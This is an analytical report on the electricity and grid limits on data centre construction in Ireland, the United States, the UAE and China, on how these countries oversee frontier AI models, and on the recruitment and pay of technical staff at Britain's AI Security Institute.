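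Take a data centre that draws 100 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year. It uses 876 GWh, and 80 per cent of that is about 701 GWh. A wind farm with a load factor of 35 per cent produces, over a year, 35 per cent of what it would produce at full power. To generate 701 GWh it needs a capacity of

700,800 MWh / (8,760 × 0.35) ≈ 229 MW.

If the developer chose solar panels with a load factor of 11 per cent, it would need about 727 MW.

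Because of the six-year period, this data centre could follow the rule exactly and still leave well over 20 per cent of its lifetime consumption unmatched by renewables. If it runs for 20 years and its developer adds no renewables until the deadline, it will use 6 × 876 = 5,256 GWh unmatched before the deadline and 14 × 175.2 = about 2,453 GWh afterwards, under the 20 per cent allowance. That is 44 per cent of its lifetime consumption. If the developer adds renewables steadily over the six years, the figure falls to 32 per cent.

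The 2021 location test remains in a milder form. The network companies must now assess each site instead of ruling out a whole region, and must regularly publish information on where the grid has room. They can still refuse a connection, and an application that fails the test goes no further. If a connected data centre breaks the generation or renewables rules, the network companies can reduce the power it may draw or make its connection "non-firm", meaning they no longer guarantee its supply.

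### Whether developers can comply

The new policy formally ends the moratorium, but complying with it would take a lot of new wind power and planning work in Ireland. Arthur Cox reports early findings by the electricity and gas network companies that demand from data centres might grow by another 5.8 GW in the medium term. Data centres drawing that much power all year would use about 51 TWh, more than the 33 TWh that the whole country used in 2025. Matching 80 per cent of that with wind power would take about 13 GW of turbines. The government's target for 2030 is 9 GW of wind on land and at least 5 GW at sea, set with the rest of the country's demand in mind. Developers will surely not build all 5.8 GW, but the renewables rule could limit data centres more than the grid does.

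A data centre may also need separate planning consents for the building, its generator and its wind farm. Each consent is a veto point where a public body or a court can stop or delay the project. In 2024 the planning authority approved a €1.6 billion data centre near Ennis, in the west of Ireland. Opponents, including Friends of the Irish Environment, challenged the approval in court and lost (Deegan, *High Court clears way for €1.6bn data centre plan for Co Clare*). The case ended in October 2026, about two years after the approval (Irish Times, *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis*, 2026). The dispute was about planning, and the site was outside the crowded Dublin grid, so better power lines around the capital would not have shortened it.

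Financing the generators may be difficult too. New plants in Ireland can normally win ten-year contracts for being available when the system needs them, but a data centre's plant can bid only for one-year contracts. Philip Lee warns that this may make banks less willing to lend, and that data centres could pass the cost on to their customers.

### The case before the High Court

Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth are challenging the new policy in the High Court. Friends of the Earth Ireland announced on 27 April that the court had given them permission to proceed (*Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision*, 2026). The groups argue that the rules breach Irish climate law and the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and would tie Ireland to fossil gas for years. The hearing opened in November (The Irish Times, *High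 Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The regulator's lawyers replied that it had broken no climate law and that its primary role was to protect the security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026).

Section 15 of Ireland's Climate Act requires public bodies to act consistently with the national climate objectives. The CRU says this gives it no new powers. TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres, it's about data centres* quotes its view that the Act is not a sufficient legal basis for requiring specific emissions cuts from applicants. The CRU therefore based the 80 per cent rule on an older electricity law that requires it to take account of renewable energy policy. A critic quoted in the same article replied that the Act governs how the CRU uses its existing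 powers.

The critics gained support from a Supreme Court ruling on Coolglass, a proposed wind farm in County Laois. The court partly upheld a High Court decision in favour of climate action, according to The Journal's *Energy regulator urged to scrap data centre policy*. Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for the opposition party Sinn Féin, concluded that the CRU should withdraw its policy and start again. She argues in *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable* that the regulator "could just say no" to data centres that conflict with Ireland's climate obligations. However, Coolglass concerned a wind farm, and the High Court has yet to decide what the same climate duty requires of a regulator that sets terms for electricity users. Arthur Cox adds that EU law lists the grounds on which a network company may refuse a connection, so a refusal on climate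 grounds would have to fit one of them.

The two sides also disagree about what the 80 per cent rule achieves. Jerry Mac Evilly of Friends of the Earth called it "merely an accounting exercise", because the rule compares yearly totals. In the example above, the wind farm sends the grid 129 MW more than the data centre needs when the wind is strong. In still weather it sends nothing, and gas plants will probably fill much of the gap. But the surplus can replace gas that other customers would have used, so the rule does reduce emissions if the wind farm would not have been built without it. This is uncertain because, although the rule excludes farms that have already had a subsidy contract, a developer could sell its output to a data centre instead of entering the next state auction, and the country would have no more wind power than before. Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and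 European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, told The Irish Times (2026) that the target was a step change, but conceded that the six years could involve significant use of fossil fuels.

Until the court rules, developers have to plan under a policy that may not last. Zara West, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expected the case to affect data centre development by adding to regulatory uncertainty. If the groups win, developers could be back under the 2021 direction or waiting for a third set of rules.

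### Household bills and gas

Opponents also say that households pay for the data centres. Lynn Boylan's *Households forced to pay more to subsidise energy bills for big companies* claims that network charges will fall by 6 to 20 per cent for the largest users, such as data centres, and rise by up to 26 per cent for small businesses. Boylan objects that the regulator gave twelve reasons for higher charges without mentioning data centres. *We must pull the plug on data centres* (Bresnihan 2026) partly blames data centres for rising energy costs and says they divert energy from development that society needs more.

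These figures show how charges are changing but not who caused the costs. A large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills when the network has room, because it helps pay for existing lines. When the network is full, the same customer forces the company to build new lines, which can raise everyone's bills. Dublin's network is full, so the critics' claim is plausible there. The new rules give the claim some further support. Under Arthur Cox's reading, sites between 1 and 10 MVA will avoid some network charges by generating their own power, leaving other customers to cover more of the fixed costs. Larger sites will pay charges on what they use.

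The environmental groups have a strong argument about gas. The CRU accepts storage as well as generation, but the plant must be available without limits on its running time except for maintenance. Batteries run down within hours, so many developers will probably choose gas. A data centre with its own gas turbines reduces the strain on the electricity grid but relies more on the gas network, and Ireland imports most of its gas through pipelines from Britain. The CRU added no new rules for gas connections, although it plans to consult on contracts under which gas supply could be interrupted. The government opposes "islanded" data centres, which run mainly on their own fossil fuel and never connect to the electricity grid.

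### Inability and choice

A state may be unable to connect a data centre because it lacks the wires, power stations or working procedures. It may also be able to connect the site but choose not to, because it would rather keep the electricity for something else or avoid the emissions. The developer has no connection in either case, but better engineers and faster permits help only when the state is unable to provide one. When the state has chosen not to, that choice is for voters and parliament to debate.

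The industry describes something closer to inability than choice. It wanted clear rules but got four years of uncertainty, and when the policy came out, the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland welcomed the clarity for investors. Environmental groups see a choice that the regulator keeps getting wrong. *Ireland to miss climate targets* (Costa, 2026) reported evidence to a parliamentary committee that Ireland could not credibly lead on phasing out fossil fuels while promoting an "ever-expanding energy demand" from data centres.

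A shortage of electricity and grid capacity appears to have forced Ireland to limit data centres. The 2021 criteria all concern network limits and security of supply, and none mentions emissions. The regulator's draft policy of February 2025 still had no renewable quota, only a duty to report. The 80 per cent renewable quota came with the final decision, which allowed new connections again. Climate policy therefore doesn't explain the four-year stop on new connections, though it may well limit what Ireland builds next.

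Ireland put electricity supply first, as most governments would if the alternative were blackouts. Its decision to honour every earlier contract in full is more debatable. Companies with early contracts are free to grow until 2034, while newcomers have to provide their own power stations. The state could perhaps have bought back some of the contracted capacity, but cancelling contracts outright would have frightened investors well beyond the data centre industry.

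Ireland's inability to connect new data centres was partly administrative. Flexible connections let customers connect before new lines are ready if they accept cuts in supply at busy times. Arthur Cox notes that Ireland had to adopt rules for such connections by 17 January 2025, and that in December the CRU was still promising a framework "in due course". The regulator also took four years to replace a direction that had stopped most new projects. Ministers supported data centres in a 2022 policy statement but could not simply overrule the CRU, which answers to a parliamentary committee. In January 2026 they published an action plan to steer the largest users towards "green energy parks" near wind and solar farms, mostly from 2030. The CRU had said that the state needed to lead planning for the industry's growth. Better coordination between ministers and the CRU would probably have produced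 a usable policy sooner, even without new power lines.

### Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands

Other small, rich countries in northern Europe have run into similar limits. In 2026 Finland stopped granting grid connections strictly in the order in which developers applied, as Britain had already done for power stations. The change adds no capacity, so it helps most where speculative applications block real ones and least where the lines are full. Denmark also has more requests for connection than its network can carry. As in Ireland, whether Denmark is unable to connect more data centres or is choosing not to depends on whether the operator would connect the next one if the line existed.

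Inability and choice are easier to separate in the Netherlands. The Dutch grid is so congested that ordinary businesses in many regions wait for new or larger connections, which is inability. The government has also restricted data centres with computing loads of 70 MW or more to a few sites in the north, according to Philip Lee. That is a choice about land and power, and it would still apply if the grid operators cleared their waiting lists. Singapore is a purer case of choice. It stopped approving data centres in 2019 and now holds competitions that only efficient, low-emission projects can win.

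Ireland's policy is more permissive than either, since it sets no upper limit on size, but it requires more of each developer. Philip Lee considers it a possible model for other small grids. The number of data centres that apply, connect and then meet their renewable targets should show whether the policy works, but those figures won't be available for several years.

### Building data centres and overseeing AI

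The shortage affected how much computing Ireland hosts but had almost no direct effect on oversight, because most oversight in Ireland, as in Britain, does not depend on where the servers are. Irish authorities already supervise large technology companies under EU privacy law because those companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the authorities' duties under the EU's AI Act do not depend on local data centres either. The moratorium had little effect on Irish hospitals' and firms' access to AI, because they can use models that run abroad.

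Ireland could lose tax revenue and influence over companies if those unable to expand in Dublin moved their headquarters as well as their servers. The American Chamber of Commerce calls digital infrastructure foundational to attracting investment, though it represents the investors. But a headquarters also needs lawyers, engineers and a favourable tax system, and four years of restrictions have not visibly driven the big companies out.

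The state also knows little about what the data centres do. The CSO's source data have no separate category for them, so its statisticians identify them partly by searching for the names of known operators. The CSO publishes no figure for how much of the 23 per cent goes to AI. The new policy will require operators to report each year on their renewable electricity, but those reports won't show AI's share.

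In principle, Ireland, like Britain, could attach AI conditions to grid connections, such as a duty to disclose large training runs, and the network companies could enforce them by reducing a site's power. But the CRU says it lacks the legal basis to order specific emissions cuts, which are much closer to its work than AI is, so a condition about AI would almost certainly need a new law.

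## The United States, the United Arab Emirates and China: building at gigawatt scale

Ireland's data centres together drew an average of about 0.9 GW in 2025. By late November 2026 a single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, could draw more than that. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the site's IT power (power for computing hardware alone) at 1.246 GW. Epoch tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas.

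These figures allow only rough comparisons. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the true figure for a site within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80 per cent of the time, so Colossus 2 could plausibly have between 890 MW and 1,740 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and leans towards the United States. It includes very little of China, partly because China publishes fewer permits. GLOBAÏA's *The Build-out* (2026) counts only 3 Chinese sites among the 86 in an earlier version. An Epoch estimate of all AI computing is a better guide to relative size. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives it as about 70 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

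| | United States | United Arab Emirates | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Most of the 15.7 GW that Epoch tracks; largest site 1,246 MW | Nothing yet at the Abu Dhabi campus; 200 MW in commissioning | No reliable total; Huawei's Horinger site has 170 MW |
| On the way | Largest planned site 2,263 MW, due in 2028 | First 1 GW of a 5 GW plan, now under revision | Horinger due to reach 351 MW in early 2028 |
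| Building time | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Nearly 19 months from announcement to finished buildings for 200 MW | 20 months to the first 42 MW, 34 months to 170 MW |
| Who can stop a project | Local voters and councils, state regulators, courts | The rulers of Abu Dhabi; Washington, through chip exports | Central and local government |
| Main limits on growth | Grid connections, turbines, memory chips, local opposition | Export licences, war | Advanced chips |

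The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the market these countries are building for to roughly double by 2030. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, and that AI-focused sites will triple their use. In November 2026 the agency's *World Energy Outlook* put the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is 515 TWh more than in 2025, or 59 GW of continuous demand. Data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so the world would need roughly 73 to 98 GW of new sites. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes about half of the growth in American electricity demand this decade to data centres.

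### How long a big data centre takes

Leicht's benchmark for building a big data centre was 18 to 24 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* supports this for the largest sites, which go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI (2025) likewise found that gigawatt sites can take two years or less. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which describes Epoch's database, gives a wider range of construction times, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

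Two American sites have grown at different speeds. The owner of Colossus 2 bought a warehouse for the site in March 2025 and had about 1.2 GW of IT power there 20 months later. Construction began on OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the campus had reached 824 MW after 29 months.

Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing, so it leaves out the months or years a developer spends finding land, getting permits and applying for power. When satellite images show a finished roof, Epoch assumes the building starts operating 150 days later unless cooling or power equipment is still missing, so some of the short construction times partly reflect this assumption. Its 1 GW milestone also includes cooling, so a site can pass it with only 710 to 830 MW of computing hardware.

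The benchmark therefore describes fast American projects, measured from the start of site work. A country that needs three years is within the American range but has little to offer a company that could build in Texas in two. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a company might accept a slower site abroad because it does not want all its computing in one country or because it fears a backlash against data centres at home. Leicht thought these reasons would not outweigh a four-year wait.

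### American rules for connecting very large users

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, while the states regulate supply to final customers. FERC has had standard procedures for connecting power stations since 2003 but had none for large customers, so data centre developers negotiated with local utilities under state rules.

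In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a national procedure for electricity users above 20 MW that connect to the transmission network. Under the proposal, they would pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. Those that brought their own generation, or agreed to have their supply cut when the grid was short, would have their connection requests studied faster. State regulators objected that the procedure would take over their powers. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, to write rules for data centres that connect beside a power station.

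Texas's grid is largely separate from its neighbours' and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025, applies to users of 75 MW or more. Developers must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the first study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. These requirements address the kind of duplicate applications that swell Britain's queue. In an emergency, the grid operator can also cut off large users that connected after 2025.

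The law did not stop the queue from growing. The IEA (2026) reports that requests from large users in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW in January 2026. That is 2.7 times the state's record peak demand of 85 GW, almost the same ratio as in Britain. The state's regulator was still writing the detailed rules, so these figures are only an early test of the law. But the study fee alone was unlikely to deter many speculators, because for a 1 GW site it is $100 per MW, while the lowest refundable fee in Ofgem's proposal is £237,500 per MW.

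In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved stricter terms, under which new data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. The utility, AEP Ohio, then reported that requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This is better evidence for Ofgem's approach than anything in Britain so far, though some of the withdrawn projects may have moved to states with easier terms.

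### Gas turbines as a way round the queue

The IEA puts the wait for a grid connection at five to ten years in many places, so developers increasingly plan to generate electricity on site. They usually plan to burn natural gas in turbines beside the data centre, start operating on that power, and connect to the grid later.

This is expensive, because a data centre without a grid connection has no other power stations to draw on when a turbine breaks. Demand from AI computers also fluctuates, sometimes by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a developer has to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site needs.

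On-site gas may not be faster than a grid connection either. Turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and a new order can take around five years to arrive, about as long as the shorter grid waits. It works best for companies that ordered early or can buy other equipment. *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (Chacko, 2026) reports that the turbine shortage is pushing developers towards engines that arrive sooner and pollute more. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

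Even the low end of that range would equal about three-quarters of the 20.4 GW that all the sites in Epoch's database can draw today, so on-site gas can substitute for grid capacity. It also shifts the burden to other regulators. At Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, the company ran gas turbines for about a year, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment, before the county health department issued a permit in July 2025. The site opened quickly partly because air-quality enforcement lagged behind construction.

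### Why the country with the most veto points leads

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons. Opponents had already blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count cited by the IEA.

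A local veto in the United States covers a small area, however, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in another. If a developer applies in four places that decide independently, each with an even chance of refusal, the chance of getting no site is about 6 per cent (0.5⁴). If one national regulator decides for all four, that chance is 50 per cent. In Ireland, a single direction from the regulator stopped most new projects around Dublin, where nearly all developers wanted to build.

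US states also compete for the projects. At least 37 offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, according to the IEA, so a developer can look for the best terms as well as the least local opposition.

This advantage depends on places deciding independently, and the November results suggest that they increasingly don't. If voters in most counties hold the same view, applying in more of them helps much less. Developers also have fewer suitable sites than the map suggests. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), 19 of the 21 large American sites that builders are working on are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. A few more elections like November's could make local consent the main limit on construction in the states where most building happens.

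Size and money also explain much of the American lead. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts demand from American AI data centres at up to 30 GW by late 2027, equal to about 5 per cent of American generation, 50 per cent of French generation and 90 per cent of British generation. The largest technology companies planned to invest about $715 billion in 2026, more than the American energy sector invested in 2024. They are based in the United States and need no export licence to install American chips there.

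Little of this is state capacity in the ordinary sense. American utilities connect new users slowly, and the federal government was still working out its role while developers built. Private money, spare land and competition among 50 states made up for that. The American case is the hardest of all the cases to reconcile with the claim that countries need efficient public administration to get data centres built. Smaller countries could not easily copy it, because they have neither the companies nor 50 jurisdictions for developers to choose from.

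### The Abu Dhabi campus and its export licences

The United Arab Emirates has hardly any domestic veto points. In May 2025 the Emirati and U.S. presidents unveiled a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1 GW data centre, under an agreement between their governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, the UAE's AI champion, as leader of the consortium that will build the campus. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and its partners.

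*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that builders finished the first two buildings in December 2026. These will hold 200 MW, or 4 per cent of the original plan. They are not yet running, as Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, when engineers test power and cooling before customers move in. The buildings were finished nearly 19 months after the announcement, which is within Leicht's benchmark, but they provide only a fifth of a gigawatt.

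A data centre is useless without chips, and here the country depends on Washington. Epoch's method gives a sense of how many it needs. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws 1.4 kW, and the other equipment around it multiplies that by about 1.74, so each chip needs about 2.4 kW. Two hundred megawatts would hold

200,000 kW / 2.436 kW ≈ 82,000 chips,

and the first gigawatt about 410,000. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, enough for about 85 MW. Permission for purchases on a large scale came in July 2026. It followed Emirati help in the American military campaign in the Middle East, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Emirates had been asking for years.

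The campus therefore needed licences that no improvement in Emirati planning or power supply could have secured. It is less clear whether needing them delayed the campus, because the approval came five months before the first buildings were ready. It certainly weakened the country's bargaining position. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates had struggled to persuade Washington to export the chips at all and so could not ask for much else, such as guaranteed access to the best models.

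War has since become another limit. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six sources, that the government was reconsidering the plan after the war with Iran (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Iran had named the campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus. Each will need its own power lines, cooling and security, so the change will probably make the project slower and more expensive.

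Electricity is less of a problem for now. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus at full size could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. Data centres already take about that share in Ireland, where they helped to exhaust the grid around Dublin. The Emirates can plan power stations and data centres together, which Ireland did not do, but they would have to add the supply within a few years.

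### China: plenty of power, too few advanced chips

China can supply far more electricity than its AI industry needs. Epoch estimates that 30 GW of AI data centres would use about 2.5 per cent of China's power generation, half the American share. Under a programme called "East Data, West Compute", the central government steers data centres from the crowded coast to western and northern regions with cheap power. Local governments compete to host them, and residents do not vote on whether to accept them.

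Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the best documented result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the land clearing to October 2023. The first building was running in June 2025 with 42 MW. A second followed in May 2026 and a third in August 2026, bringing the site to 170 MW. Epoch finds that a building there takes about two years from the start of shell construction to near full operation. That pace is ordinary and slower than at the best American sites, which are also far larger.

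The chips widen the gap further. Epoch measures computing in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s at 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1,475,000, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Huawei's chips do about 40 per cent as much computing per unit of power as those in Colossus 2. China could make up for this by using more electricity. Matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency would take about 3.1 GW, a quarter of one per cent of Chinese generation on Epoch's figures. But it would also take 18 times as many chips as Horinger has, and China cannot make enough of them.

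The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total computing output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argues that Huawei cannot catch up, and that Nvidia should not be allowed to sell China its H200 chip. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing in one year than Chinese industry could produce before 2028 or 2029. The council favours export controls, but its estimates and Epoch's both indicate that a lack of chips is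 holding China back.

Some Chinese centres nevertheless stand partly empty. Reported server rack occupancy in the Horinger area is about 76 per cent. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, a March 2025 MIT Technology Review article by Caiwei Chen, cites Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing was unused. Chen describes local governments and inexperienced investors who rushed to build, often with a poor mix of chips and far from customers who needed quick responses. The 80 per cent figure is old and second-hand, but later events support the general picture. The IEA notes that senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment, and that China has cancelled many projects.

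China can have both a shortage of chips and a surplus of data centres because AI companies want large, connected clusters of the newest chips. A half-empty building in a remote province with older chips doesn't meet that need. China was good at approving and powering buildings, but quick approval did some harm because nobody had to show that a building would have users.

### Who oversees frontier models in the three countries

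These three countries can build quickly, but they are not all among the best at oversight, which suggests that the ability to build quickly doesn't bring good oversight with it.

Congress has passed no law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing, and CAISI tests models that companies offer under voluntary agreements. A September 2025 California law goes further. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers, but it gives officials no power to approve a model before release. In June 2026 a federal order blocked two models, which showed that Washington can stop a release, but the government had no standing system for deciding when to do so.

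The Emirates have a minister for AI and a non-binding national charter of principles. G42 signed the voluntary safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit and has published its own framework for dangerous capabilities. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so the state would largely be overseeing itself. Any outside checks on OpenAI's models at the Abu Dhabi campus will come mainly from the United States.

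Of the three countries, China has the strictest controls on releasing AI models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their services could influence public opinion. The state can clearly keep a model off the market, but its tests have mostly looked for forbidden content, above all political content, rather than for loss of control or help with weapons. A government-backed standards committee added those two dangers to its list of AI risks in 2025, in a framework that is not binding.

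Each of these arrangements would be possible with a tenth of the data centres. The American and Chinese governments have some authority over frontier developers because the developers are based in their countries. The Emirates will host a great deal of computing for a foreign developer but have gained almost no such authority.

### Whether faster building makes AI safer

The argument that computing power gives a state influence is strongest for the country that supplies the chips. In return for chips, the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to keep the technology from reaching others. Washington could in principle add conditions about testing. The host country can shut the data centre down, as Britain can with its own.

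Very large sites are also easier to oversee because outsiders can see them. Epoch first hears of most sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then locates and measures them with satellite images, recognising data centres by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. While looking for one of Meta's sites, it found Amazon and Microsoft sites it hadn't known about. Governments that agreed to limit large training runs could check for undeclared sites in a similar way. But satellites don't show what the machines are doing, and Epoch often cannot tell which company is using a site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing unless cloud companies have to identify their customers, as banks do.

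Critics object that faster building gives everyone less time to adapt. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, partly so that democratic institutions could catch up with the technology. According to Epoch, the power of the largest AI site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity about every seven. At that rate, if a government took 18 months to write a rule, as Ofgem will have done for its queue, the largest site would have about 3.5 times as much power and 6 times as much computing capacity by the time the rule arrived. Vaintrob's point about a constant delay applies here too.

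Quicker permits in one country do not necessarily speed up AI everywhere, because something other than permits may limit the world's supply of computing. The IEA cites analysts who think that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. If memory is the binding constraint, a faster grid in Britain or Finland changes where the chips go but not the total number. A country that built quickly would then gain access or influence without making anyone much less safe.

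If powered buildings are the binding constraint, critics are right that building faster adds to the world's total computing. There is some evidence for this constraint too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Both limits probably apply, to different companies at different times. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until late 2027. When it ends, the critics' case will be stronger, because the growth of the world's computing will depend more on permits and connections.

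Slowing construction to gain time for oversight also delays hospitals and schools that want to use AI as much as it delays a developer training a dangerous model, and it does not by itself produce testers or rules. Supporters of a slowdown can fairly answer that the alternative is to strengthen oversight while building continues, and none of the three countries has done that nearly as fast as it has built.

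## Britain's AI Security Institute: hiring technical staff at higher pay

Britain has few large data centres, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) employs more than 100 technical staff to test frontier models and study their risks. It began with a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was improving faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. This account of the meeting comes from Sunak's recollection in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 reprinted in The Star.

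The institute needed people who knew how companies build frontier models, and most such people worked for those companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had run OpenAI's governance team. Others came from the security services. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director, was a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

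### Exemption from open competition

By law, the British civil service must normally recruit on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, may allow exceptions if the needs of the service justify them. Competitions take time, while AI companies normally take about a week from application to first day at work, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI and its parent department, DSIT, asked the Commission for a way round the competition requirement, arguing that the work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

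The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals". The Commission approves a type of job and a way of filling it, and AISI can then hire a small number of people on those terms without an open competition. Candidates go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI regularly reports whom it has hired. When the reports satisfied the Commission, it let DSIT make more of these appointments. Hiring without open competition invites favouritism, so the Commission also publishes the senior appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing whom AISI appointed in April 2025 for 24 months.

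AISI also takes staff on secondment from other employers, and it can offer some jobs to people of any nationality. The head of the team that attacks models' safeguards is a 25-year-old American who turned down technology jobs in San Francisco. New recruits must pass a criminal record check and get basic security clearance before they start, so AISI probably cannot hire in one week as the companies do.

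### How the pay works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance". Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advert for researchers on the control of AI agents, sets out five levels. The government also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base salary, excluding the allowance.

| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer pension contribution |
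|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

Someone who joins at the bottom of level 3 earns

£39,850 + £25,150 = £65,000,

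and the government adds 0.2897 × £39,850 = £11,545 to their pension. If the contribution applied to the whole salary, it would be £18,831. At level 7 the difference is about £20,400 a year. The allowance therefore costs the government less than an equal rise in base pay would, and it is worth less to the employee.

With the allowance, AISI pays 63 to 88 per cent more than the base salary at level 3 and 94 per cent more at level 7. The base salaries are roughly what these staff would earn without it. The gap with other technical civil servants is smaller, because the government's pay framework for digital and data staff also allows extra pay for scarce skills. AISI advertises the job as outside that framework because the role needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

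The top salary is also close to what the government pays the people in charge. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert offered £100,000 to £162,500 for running the institute. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* reports a maximum of £174,000 for the official in charge of all the department's work on AI and emerging technology. A level 7 researcher with no staff to manage could earn 83 per cent of that maximum.

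AI companies pay far more than AISI. According to The New York Times, many of AISI's staff gave up packages worth several million dollars. Even a $2 million package is about ten times AISI's top salary of £145,000, or $195,000. If AISI paid 100 technical staff $2 million each, it would spend about £149 million a year, more than twice its annual budget of £66 million.

Some recruits described the job to the newspaper as a government "tour of duty". Besides pay, AISI offers researchers access to unreleased models from several rival companies, a direct line to the prime minister's office, and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. A few years at AISI may also make them more valuable to the companies later, which would make up for part of the lost pay.

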